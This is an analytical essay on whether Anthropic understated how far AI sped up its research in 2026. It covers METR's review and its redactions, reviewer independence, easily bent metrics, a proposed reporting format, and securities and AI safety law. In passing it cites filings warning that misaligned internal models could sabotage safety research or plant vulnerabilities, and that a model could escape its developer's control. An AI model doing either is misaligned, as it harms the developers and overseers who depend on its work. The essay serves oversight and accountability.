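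In the last row of the table, AI gets credit only for its own share of the extra 9 points a year. That share would be about 7 points, so without AI the company would now gain 11.8 points a year. To progress twice as fast as it would without AI, with AI's share still at 80%, Anthropic would need to gain about 27 points a year, or 2.7 times its old pace. METR would not have been surprised by a figure that high, but its central estimate was much lower.

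Cotra interprets the threshold differently. In her summary, the pace must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. On that reading, AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling, so a share of 80% is enough, and she concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy partly supports her reading, since it requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. But it also refers to the pace the company would expect without AI's help, which could mean either the old trend or an estimate of today's pace without AI. A developer could choose between these meanings after seeing its data.

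Rounding can also determine whether an estimate counts as a doubling. Both 1.97 and 1.9 round to 2 as whole numbers, but to one decimal place 1.97 rounds to 2.0 while 1.9 stays below 2. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a rough guide to the likely values, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, so "less than two" was only slightly more likely than not to be correct for October.

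It matters more whether Anthropic must report a crossing when the evidence is uncertain, and the policy gives no rule on this for the pace. Suppose that future estimates have the same proportional uncertainty as METR's. Anthropic would have to report at a central estimate of about 1.4 if it had to do so as soon as it could not rule out a crossing, but not until about 2.5 if it could wait until it was confident that the pace had doubled. That gap is far larger than the one between 1.97 and 2.

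### METR's verdict and Anthropic's reply

METR published its review of the August Risk Report on the same day as its assessment of the acceleration. In the review, METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed what it called an early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning should come before the danger. In the assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. While staff still direct the work, they can notice problems and stop, but this reason for calling the risk low may not last. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

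METR's verdict is also very close to what Anthropic had written in private. Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. They may have had almost the same beliefs about the data and disagreed mainly about which side of the threshold to report when the answer was unclear. METR's verdict differed much more from the public version of the Risk Report.

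Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on X. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He did not dispute the finding about the threshold in the remarks Brinsa quotes. Five days after METR published, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold, though not on the basis of its July models.

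### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both of METR's publications. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

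METR published a table of the information it had seen but could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's summary says this information included important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast the company's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive. According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld them because they could help competitors move faster. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since a company worried about the speed of AI development has reason not to help its rivals speed up. The argument also suits Anthropic, because the same secrecy protects its lead.

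The argument is stronger for some of the missing evidence than for the rest. A rival could use details of bottlenecks to decide where to spend its money, and could learn from forecasts for a future model what is achievable. A single number for how fast Anthropic's methods are improving reveals much less about the methods themselves. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic could have released such a number safely, because they don't know how closely it was tied to the details.

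Publishing the redacted evidence would have let other researchers try interpretations that METR had not thought of. They could also have checked whether the evidence supports a figure of about 2 or mainly reassured METR about the public estimate of 1.9. Publication might still not have ended the argument about AI's contribution. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but thought they were acceptable if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report.

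### Understatement, uncertainty or secrecy

The best evidence that Anthropic understated AI's contribution in August is the contrast between the two versions of its report. The company believed that the factor was just below 2 and might be above it, but told the public only that it had not reached 2. Of the descriptions that agreed with its central estimate, this one sounded furthest from the threshold. A company with no stake in the answer would more naturally have written "close to 2". The July policy changes had also made the threshold harder to cross, just before the date for which the company assessed its models.

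Other parts of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* don't fit a general habit of playing down risk. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers. It also gave METR the private version, knowing that METR could publish conclusions about it. An executive who wanted to hide a crossing would have been unwise to give an outside evaluator the evidence for it.

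Honest uncertainty explains the estimate well. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, METR's benchmark analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and outside experts had expected a much smaller acceleration than the company reported. A sincere team could easily have arrived at a figure slightly below 2. But uncertainty doesn't explain why the public version left out the second half of the company's view. If Anthropic was unsure whether it had crossed the threshold, it should have told its readers that the answer was unclear, as it told METR.

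Secrecy towards rivals could explain the omission, since companies routinely remove numbers from public documents. But it explains the redactions in November better than the wording in August. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review, yet the public learned from METR that one indicator had stood at 1.97. If Anthropic was willing to let rivals see that number in November, it probably could have said "just below 2" in August without revealing much. The figure may have become less sensitive over those three months as the company's research moved on, but competitors would not have learned much from a rough speedup at either time.

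Anthropic most likely made an honest estimate near its cutoff and then described it in the way that was more comfortable for the company. It could have done so without anyone intending to mislead. A writer who had just concluded that the models were below the threshold might have published that conclusion and regarded the rest as detail. The drafts would show whether this happened. If someone replaced "roughly two" in an early public draft, the reason for the edit would matter a great deal. If the company removed the central estimate along with dozens of unrelated research figures, secrecy would become a much more convincing explanation.

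## What outside reviewers need in order to check an estimate

The public learned how close Anthropic's August estimate was to 2 only because METR had read the private version of the report. With a less cooperative developer or a more timid reviewer, the same kind of check could easily have found nothing.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes rules for choosing outside reviewers. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the reviewers or anyone above them in the organisation. None of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The company consults its board about the choice and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

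These rules would exclude shareholders as reviewers, but not friends, former employees or people who hope to work at the company, which matters in such a small field. The policy also says that a reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not "depend entirely" on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Taken literally, this would allow an organisation that gets 90% of its income from AI developers. The trust's approval is a better protection because the trustees have no financial stake in the company. But Anthropic makes the selection, so it could propose the most lenient of several qualified reviewers. The trust could prevent this by drawing up the shortlist itself.

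A bigger weakness is that Anthropic must commission a review only if it finds that a model has crossed the research-automation threshold. If the company wrongly places a model just below the threshold, it has no duty to commission a review that might find the mistake. The trust can close this gap because it may request a review whatever the company has concluded.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it can't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses a lot of free model access from the companies, which they could withdraw.

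### What the reviewer sees

In a full review under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer gets the Risk Report with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect the company's legal rights. Anthropic says it would not withhold a passage merely because it was sensitive. But a Risk Report is the company's own summary of its evidence, so a reviewer checking a speedup estimate also needs the underlying records, including each model's scores and the date staff began using it, the number of researchers, and the computing power used for experiments and training.

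A developer could distort the result by leaving a model off the list. Omitting a disappointing recent model, for example, would make scores seem to rise faster than they did. A reviewer can look for gaps by comparing the list with the company's computing records. If the listed models account for only 70% of the computing power spent on training, the reviewer should ask what the other 30% produced.

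Such checks take time. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, but METR's review of the August report came out 83 days after the report did. Because models are improving so quickly, a reviewer who starts from scratch each time will always be describing outdated models.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could keep up better because they could examine each estimate as the company made it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that companies and governments have recently shown interest in this arrangement, and cites a September essay by Amodei as one example. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share its assumptions.

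### Who can remove text

When METR ran its first pilot evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, so each developer could in practice block their disclosure.

METR has since gained more freedom, but companies can still influence what readers see. METR offered participants in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a "silent exit option", which let a company leave without an announcement. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to leave, so the remaining companies may look better than the industry as a whole. METR sent participants a draft a week before publication but did not seek their approval. It also left some removals of supporting details unmarked, based on what it called a subjective judgement about which removals mattered to its conclusions.

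In a statement of its approach dated October 14, 2026, METR described its right to disclose redactions and to say whether its findings depend on them. With these disclosures, readers still can't examine the missing evidence, but they know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

A company can also keep evidence from readers without redacting anything. Readers are less likely to notice this than a visible redaction, because a summary that omits the central estimate still looks complete. METR noted that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company had not published in full. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

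To catch omissions like this, a reviewer needs to compare the public version with the private one. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Under its current policy, Anthropic asks the reviewer in a full review to judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them affects a disagreement between the reviewer and the company. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

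The policy could also bar the company from ever withholding its own central estimate and range, or the reviewer's. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have written "not yet by a factor of 2" in August, but only with "just below 2" beside it.

### Fixing the method in advance

Even an independent reviewer with full access can produce a convenient figure by choosing the method after seeing the data. Suppose five reasonable analyses find that a company's models are improving 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.6 times as fast as before. A company that wants to report a figure below 2 can choose any of the lowest three, and a reviewer who wants attention can choose 2.6. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores produced an even wider range.

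Medical researchers guard against this by registering a drug trial's main measure before they see the results. A developer and its reviewer could do the same. They might agree in January to compare the coming year's growth in AECI scores with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, to include every model available to most staff, and to report a crossing if a doubling is more likely than not. Either could still publish other analyses, but readers would know which one was planned in advance.

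A fixed method can go out of date, for instance when models start to score close to 100% on a benchmark. The developer should be free to change the method as long as it reports at least one period under both the old and new methods. The same agreement should list the questions the reviewer will answer. Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks partway through, and a published list lets readers see when a check is dropped.

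Reviewers could also test a method on invented data. Someone would create records for an imaginary developer with a known speedup, and the analysts would try to estimate that speedup from the records. Regulators already use comparable tests in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners check, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know.

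### Which measures are hardest to bend

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They warn that companies would collect most of the data themselves and could understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect some of the data under standard protocols. This would help more with some metrics than with others.

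| Measure | How a developer could bend it | How a reviewer could check it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Choose the participants, wording and follow-up | Run the survey | Whether staff judge their own speed correctly |
| Code counts | Change what counts as code, or generate more of it | Recount from the company's records | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Benchmark trends | Choose the tests, models and dates, or train for the tests | Give every model secret tests | Why scores rose |
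| Shares of compute and headcount | Relabel projects or job titles | Compare with bills and payroll | Whether AI caused the change |
| Automation levels by task | Group tasks favourably, or rate them generously | Rate a random sample of the work | How much faster the work became |
| Pretraining loss | Choose the test text, or train on similar text | Test each model on text that only the reviewer has | Why loss fell |

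Survey results are the easiest evidence to skew because they don't exist until someone asks the question. Code counts are easy to verify, but it isn't easy to tell from them how much AI contributed to the research.

The result of a benchmark analysis can depend on which tests it includes. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities, it found one in three of its four metrics. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, was consistent with steady progress. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. A developer could make its progress look faster or slower by changing the weight of such tests in its benchmark index.

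Spending is harder to misreport because suppliers and employees have their own records of what the company paid them. Chan and colleagues propose tracking *capital share*, computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on other research costs has a capital share of 75%. If AI takes over work that people used to do, this share should rise. But buying another $4 billion of chips for larger training runs would also raise it, to 83%, even if the company didn't automate any work.

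The computing power a company uses to run its own AI agents would be more informative, especially compared with the amount it uses to serve customers. However, Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive, and a developer could lower the figure by classifying some of its agents' work as testing. Headcount is less sensitive but ambiguous. As AI improves, a company may need fewer researchers, or it may hire more because each one achieves more.

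Spending records are therefore the hardest of these measures to distort, but they are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Surveys ask about AI's contribution directly but are the easiest to distort. A reviewer needs several measures with different weaknesses, and should investigate when the measures disagree.

Some of the proposed metrics would also replace guesses in published calculations. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to track how researchers divide their time, which would show whether coding takes up more or less of the day than it did before AI. Kwa's model leaves this open. Another metric, compute efficiency, is how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same score. It would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, which Greenblatt and Cotra had to do by assumption.

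### What an average level of automation can hide

Anthropic has begun to report what share of its research falls at each of six levels of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, AI does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise it and approve the results. Anthropic also said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it had measured.

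These levels are more informative than code share because they cover the whole research process. But as Pistillo and colleagues point out, an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. People may still be involved in most of the company's work while AI is already improving one part of the technology almost by itself.

Suppose two companies each have ten lines of research, with ten equally long tasks in each line. AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks at each company, so both would report 26%. It does those tasks 20 times as fast as people would. At one company these tasks are spread evenly, so every line has to wait for people and moves about 1.3 times as fast as before. At the other, AI leads all the tasks in two lines and only six elsewhere. Those two lines move 20 times as fast (if they have enough chips), while the rest barely speed up.

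Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the level for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A developer could avoid the flag by defining its research lines broadly, so that each includes at least one task led by a person. To prevent this, the reviewer could choose a few recent improvements to a model and trace each back through the people and agents that worked on it.

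The ratio of AI work to human work is less useful, because one large project can change it a great deal. In November, OpenAI reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from the 3.1 it had announced in September. OpenAI also ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran throughout, that is 110,000 eight-hour workdays. In a hypothetical research organisation of 1,000 people, this project alone would raise the ratio by about 5.5 for a month.

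### What outsiders can do with OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on November 22, 2026, gives a record of its base models' average pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is 0.69, and if it gives 60%, the loss is 0.51.

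Because the data were available, outsiders could calculate the trend themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's description. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR could not have made this calculation from a phrase such as "faster progress" alone.

The acceleration is surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the loss that a better model could avoid. Starting from 1.00, the avoidable loss falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each increase removes less than the one before.

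The data can't show what caused the acceleration. OpenAI may have trained much larger models, its researchers may have had better ideas, or AI may have helped them find and test those ideas. The choice of test could matter too. If OpenAI trained its recent models on more code that resembles its own, their loss on that code would fall faster than their general ability rose.

A rough calculation shows why the figure of seven should not be read as a research speedup. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, more computing power and better methods together have the same effect as making the training run nine times larger. On the simple curve above, making loss fall seven times as fast would take at least seven years of that growth in one year, or almost a five-million-fold increase. That is very hard to believe, so something the curve leaves out, such as the type of training data, probably changed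 as well.

OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by publishing each model's training compute and its loss on several kinds of text. If loss fell sharply on OpenAI's code but not on novels or legal documents, better training data for code would be a likely cause. To estimate AI's role, a reviewer would need internal evidence. OpenAI could retrain small models with one improvement removed at a time to see how much each had contributed, and the reviewer could then ask how researchers had found the most important ones. The reviewer would still have to use judgement when a person had the idea and AI ran a hundred experiments to show that it worked.

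### Secrets, cost and scarce reviewers

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

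A company can publish useful evidence without giving away its methods. It could set its first year's compute efficiency to 100 and report later years relative to that, which would reveal the trend but not the amount of computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest combining some figures across the industry or showing them only to auditors and governments. If evidence has to stay secret, a second team could analyse it separately and publish its own estimate, so readers would learn whether the two groups had drawn the same conclusion.

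Cost is a weaker objection. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Even if a researcher costs $1 million a year, that is about $500,000, or roughly 0.001% of what Anthropic planned to raise in November. Anthropic's staff also prepared data and gave interviews, but this probably doesn't change the comparison much. Reviewers can also raise money themselves, as METR did when it obtained commitments of about $71 million in six months.

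Qualified people are harder to find. Between March and early November 2026, METR published at least eight reviews, model evaluations or security tests involving Anthropic or OpenAI. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a description from inside METR of independent organisations feeling "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development". The shortage also makes outside opinion less varied than it looks. Kwa, Cotra and Greenblatt, who produced some of the best-known estimates of researcher uplift, all now work at METR, so they are not three separate checks on METR, even though they don't always agree.

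Specialists in other fields could do some of the review. An accountant can check payroll and computing bills without knowing how to train a model, and a survey firm can question staff. AI researchers would then have more time for the parts that need their expertise, such as judging whether a benchmark still measures anything useful.

The hardest problem is that reviewers depend on companies for access. METR acknowledges that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the design of its pilot, including the silent exit option. Reviewers don't always lose access after criticizing a company, though. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any developer had given it before. That is encouraging, but it was one company's choice.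 A contract guaranteeing access for several years would protect a reviewer better, because the company could not drop the reviewer after an unwelcome finding.

Reviewers can also do some work without developers' permission. In METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush use public records to analyze whether AI has sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records can't show how fast one company's research is moving. But if developers reported ever larger speedups for years while public discoveries came no faster, outsiders would have reason to doubt the reports.

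### A minimum format for speedup claims

Most confusion over published figures comes from a few missing details, which a developer could supply in a short table. The entries below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Pace of capability progress |
| Period and models | January to June 2027; all nine models available to most staff |
| Baseline | March 2024 to October 2025, not adjusted for AI's help at the time |
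| Estimate | 1.9, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Chance of being above the threshold of 2 | 40% |
| Other analyses planned in advance | 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4 |
| AI's share of the increase | 50% to 90%, compared with the same staff and chips without AI |
| Growth in other inputs over the past year | Researchers 30%; experiment compute 150%; training compute 100% |
| Changes to the method | None since the last report |
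| Evidence withheld | Details of training methods; the reviewer says they do not affect the estimate |
| Reviewer | Name, source of funding, records seen and its own estimate |

A developer should complete the same table for figures it uses in sales or fundraising. If it tells customers that its engineers produce eight times as much code, the table would show that the quantity is a multiple of code output, which years it is compared with, and who counts as a contributor. In an interview, an executive could give just the quantity, the baseline and the estimate in one sentence.

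A developer could still fill in the table evasively, for instance by giving a range so wide that it can't be wrong. This is why the developer must also state the chance that the pace is above the threshold. Later models make it easier to see how fast earlier ones were improving, so a reviewer can check past estimates. If a developer gave a 40% chance in ten reports and the pace turned out to be above 2 in nine of those periods, its estimates were probably too low.

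## How law can penalise false estimates and require disclosure

A developer can voluntarily adopt a good format for its speedup claims and abandon it the following year, but legal requirements are harder to abandon. Existing securities and consumer laws mainly protect investors and customers, who tend to lose money when a company exaggerates. The newer AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union protect the public, which is at greater risk when a developer understates how fast its research is moving.

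### Exaggeration in a share offering

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if this document contained a false statement about an important fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

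Suppose Anthropic sold its 801 million shares at $74, the middle of its estimated range, and the price fell to $64 when investors learned that a speedup figure in the offering document was false. Buyers could claim $10 a share, or about $8 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that the company could show had another cause.

The threat of such lawsuits matters because no official verifies the figures beforehand. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff may ask a company to clarify or expand its filing, but they do not audit its research.

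A broader rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, also covers interviews, essays and private fundraising. Investors who sue under it have to prove that the speaker knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. An executive who repeats a colleague's inflated figure in good faith would probably escape liability.

Understatement can also violate Rule 10b-5. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, shareholders who had sold their shares too cheaply sued a company that had denied it was discussing a merger. A listed developer that falsely denied a large research speedup could likewise face claims from people who sold before the truth raised the share price. But Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in August 2026, when it said AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, so few people could have lost money this way.

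### Vague optimism, opinions and forecasts

Courts rarely punish a company for calling its AI "transformative", because they assume reasonable investors ignore such praise. They are more likely to punish a false claim that AI wrote more than 80% of merged code, because it can be checked against the company's records.

A claimed research speedup is harder to classify because it is an estimate of something nobody can observe, but the law would probably treat it as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. One of its examples was a company that says it believes it is obeying the law but has not consulted a lawyer. By the same logic, a developer that told investors "we believe AI has doubled the speed of our research" could face liability if its only evidence was an informal staff poll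 and it did not disclose this.

A 1995 law gives listed companies' forecasts extra protection. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast if it came with specific warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law excludes initial public offerings, so a forecast in Anthropic's offering document is riskier for the company than the same forecast on an earnings call a year later. However, courts have a similar doctrine that can protect forecasts in offerings.

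To challenge Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, a critic would have had to show that he did not believe it when he made it. He later called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, which was a claim about what had already happened. Such a claim is much easier to test than a forecast, and a company has less excuse for getting it wrong.

### Companies that overstated their AI

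American regulators have brought several cases over what they call *AI washing*, in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use clients' data in its machine learning when it did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about how often people had to help the system take orders. Presto paid no penalty.

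The case of Nate, a shopping app, is closer to a dispute about automation levels. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said the true automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers abroad placed the orders by hand. Nate was a private company, so unlisted developers can also face this kind of case.

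Investors can also sue on their own. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let a lawsuit proceed against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, over what it had said in its offering document about using AI in logistics.

Consumer law covers claims made to customers. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general text. The commission does not need to prove intent, and it expects companies to have evidence for what they advertise. If an AI developer used its own eightfold increase in code to suggest that customers would be eight times as productive, it would need evidence about customers' productivity.

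These cases all concerned claims that someone could check against records or a test, and no court had to decide how fast a laboratory would have moved without AI. A case against a developer that made up the share of its code written by AI would closely resemble the Nate case. A developer that chose a high but defensible estimate of how much AI sped up its research would be much harder to penalise.

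### What Anthropic told prospective shareholders

Anthropic's statements about AI's role in its research became more definite over fifteen days:

| Filing date in 2026 | What Anthropic told prospective shareholders |
|---|---|
| October 26 | Its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research |
| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" its research-automation threshold |
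| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build |

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic mentioned AI's growing share of its code to explain the risk that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine its research, including its safety research, or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. Nolan (2026) quotes the filing in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

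The best-known statement came a week later, when Anthropic said that its internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

According to the Chinese translation in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic also admitted in the new passage that it had previously failed to promptly notice a large increase in its research speed, and might do so again. It said that no current model had crossed the threshold, that it was still assessing the data, and that it was considering changing its policy to keep people in charge of developing frontier models.

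The admission makes it more plausible that Anthropic's earlier estimates were honest. If the company noticed the acceleration late, it may have believed in April that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling. But the admission also helps the company legally, because investors who had read that it might miss an acceleration would find it harder to complain if it did.

None of these statements includes a speedup figure. They rely on Anthropic's definition of the threshold, which specifies a doubling, but an investor would have to look that up. Anthropic was more precise about code in its publicity. It had announced the eightfold increase in June, and by November it was also saying that Claude had written more than 90% of its merged code, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

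In its publicity, Anthropic said a lot about code and little about the pace of capability progress. In the offering document, it was vaguer about code but far more direct about the pace. A careful lawyer might well prefer this arrangement, because "a large and growing share" is almost impossible to disprove, while printing "eight times" in the registration statement would expose the company to lawsuits over the baseline, the definition of a contributor and the value of the extra code.

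Securities rules allow such differences. A company preparing its first share sale can generally keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives customers, as long as it does not aim the information at investors, although investors can still read it.

### Why a risk factor can be candid

A risk factor is a passage that tells investors what could harm a company's business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing and 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's.

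Companies have an incentive to include many warnings. If leaving one out creates a 5% chance of having to pay the $8 billion from the earlier example, the expected cost is $400 million. Including it takes one paragraph and may slightly reduce investor enthusiasm. Companies therefore warn about many things they do not expect to happen, so the words "may imminently meet" are weaker evidence of what Anthropic believed than they first appear.

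The words are still informative because they refer to a defined threshold and to Anthropic's own internal estimates. Many companies could warn that AI might speed up their research in dangerous ways, but Anthropic would have found it hard to write these words if its estimates had contradicted them.

A company can also be sued for describing a problem as only a possibility after it has happened. The federal appeals court that covers California allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook partly because both companies had warned of possible harm from data problems that, according to the investors, had already occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

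Anthropic would have faced a similar risk if it had concluded it had met its threshold but continued to write "may". METR published its disagreement with the company three days after the November 2 filing, and Anthropic changed the wording five days later. Legal pressure could explain the change, but so could the assessment of the data already under way. Section 11 applies to the version of the document that takes effect, so Anthropic had good reason to settle the question before selling any shares.

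Securities law gives companies less reason to be candid about harm to everyone else. In the October filing, Anthropic said that rapid progress might outrun its safety measures, leading to incidents or regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Nolan called the filing's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger quite a lot, mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. These opinions are compatible, because Nolan was comparing the filing with those of other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with the size of the danger he sees.

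### Understatement under AI safety laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all build on the safety frameworks that developers first wrote voluntarily. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
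|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Developer must publish and follow it | Much the same as California | Developer must give it to the EU's AI Office, follow it and, where necessary, publish a summary |
| Risks from internal use | Developer must assess them and send summaries to a state office, normally every three months | Much the same as California | Code covers development of models headed for the market |
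| Misleading statements | Banned, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Much the same as California | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who deal with the most serious safety risks | No special protection | EU-wide protection for reporting breaches of the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

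SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about whether they are following their frameworks.

The first of these bans may not cover claims about a research speedup. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain routes such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Faster research could make such incidents more likely, but it is not one of the routes. The ban on misleading statements about the framework fits better, because a developer applies its framework when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

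SB 53 makes developers follow frameworks that they write themselves. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the state does not have to agree with those reasons. A developer could therefore legally raise its research-automation threshold just before reaching it, as long as it published the change and the reasons on time. A strict framework also gives a developer more ways to break the law than a vague one does.

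In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, so the accusation was not an enforcement action.

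The EU's code deals with research automation more directly, listing the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for serious risks. Under the code, developers should also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. A developer that had privately forecast reaching a higher tier within months would find it hard to give a complete answer without disclosing that forecast.

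The code and the American laws work less well for models that a developer never releases, which are the ones most likely to be speeding up research. In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. If it uses a model only internally, it sends its risk assessments to the state in confidence. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, and it's unclear how far it applies to a model that stays inside an American laboratory.

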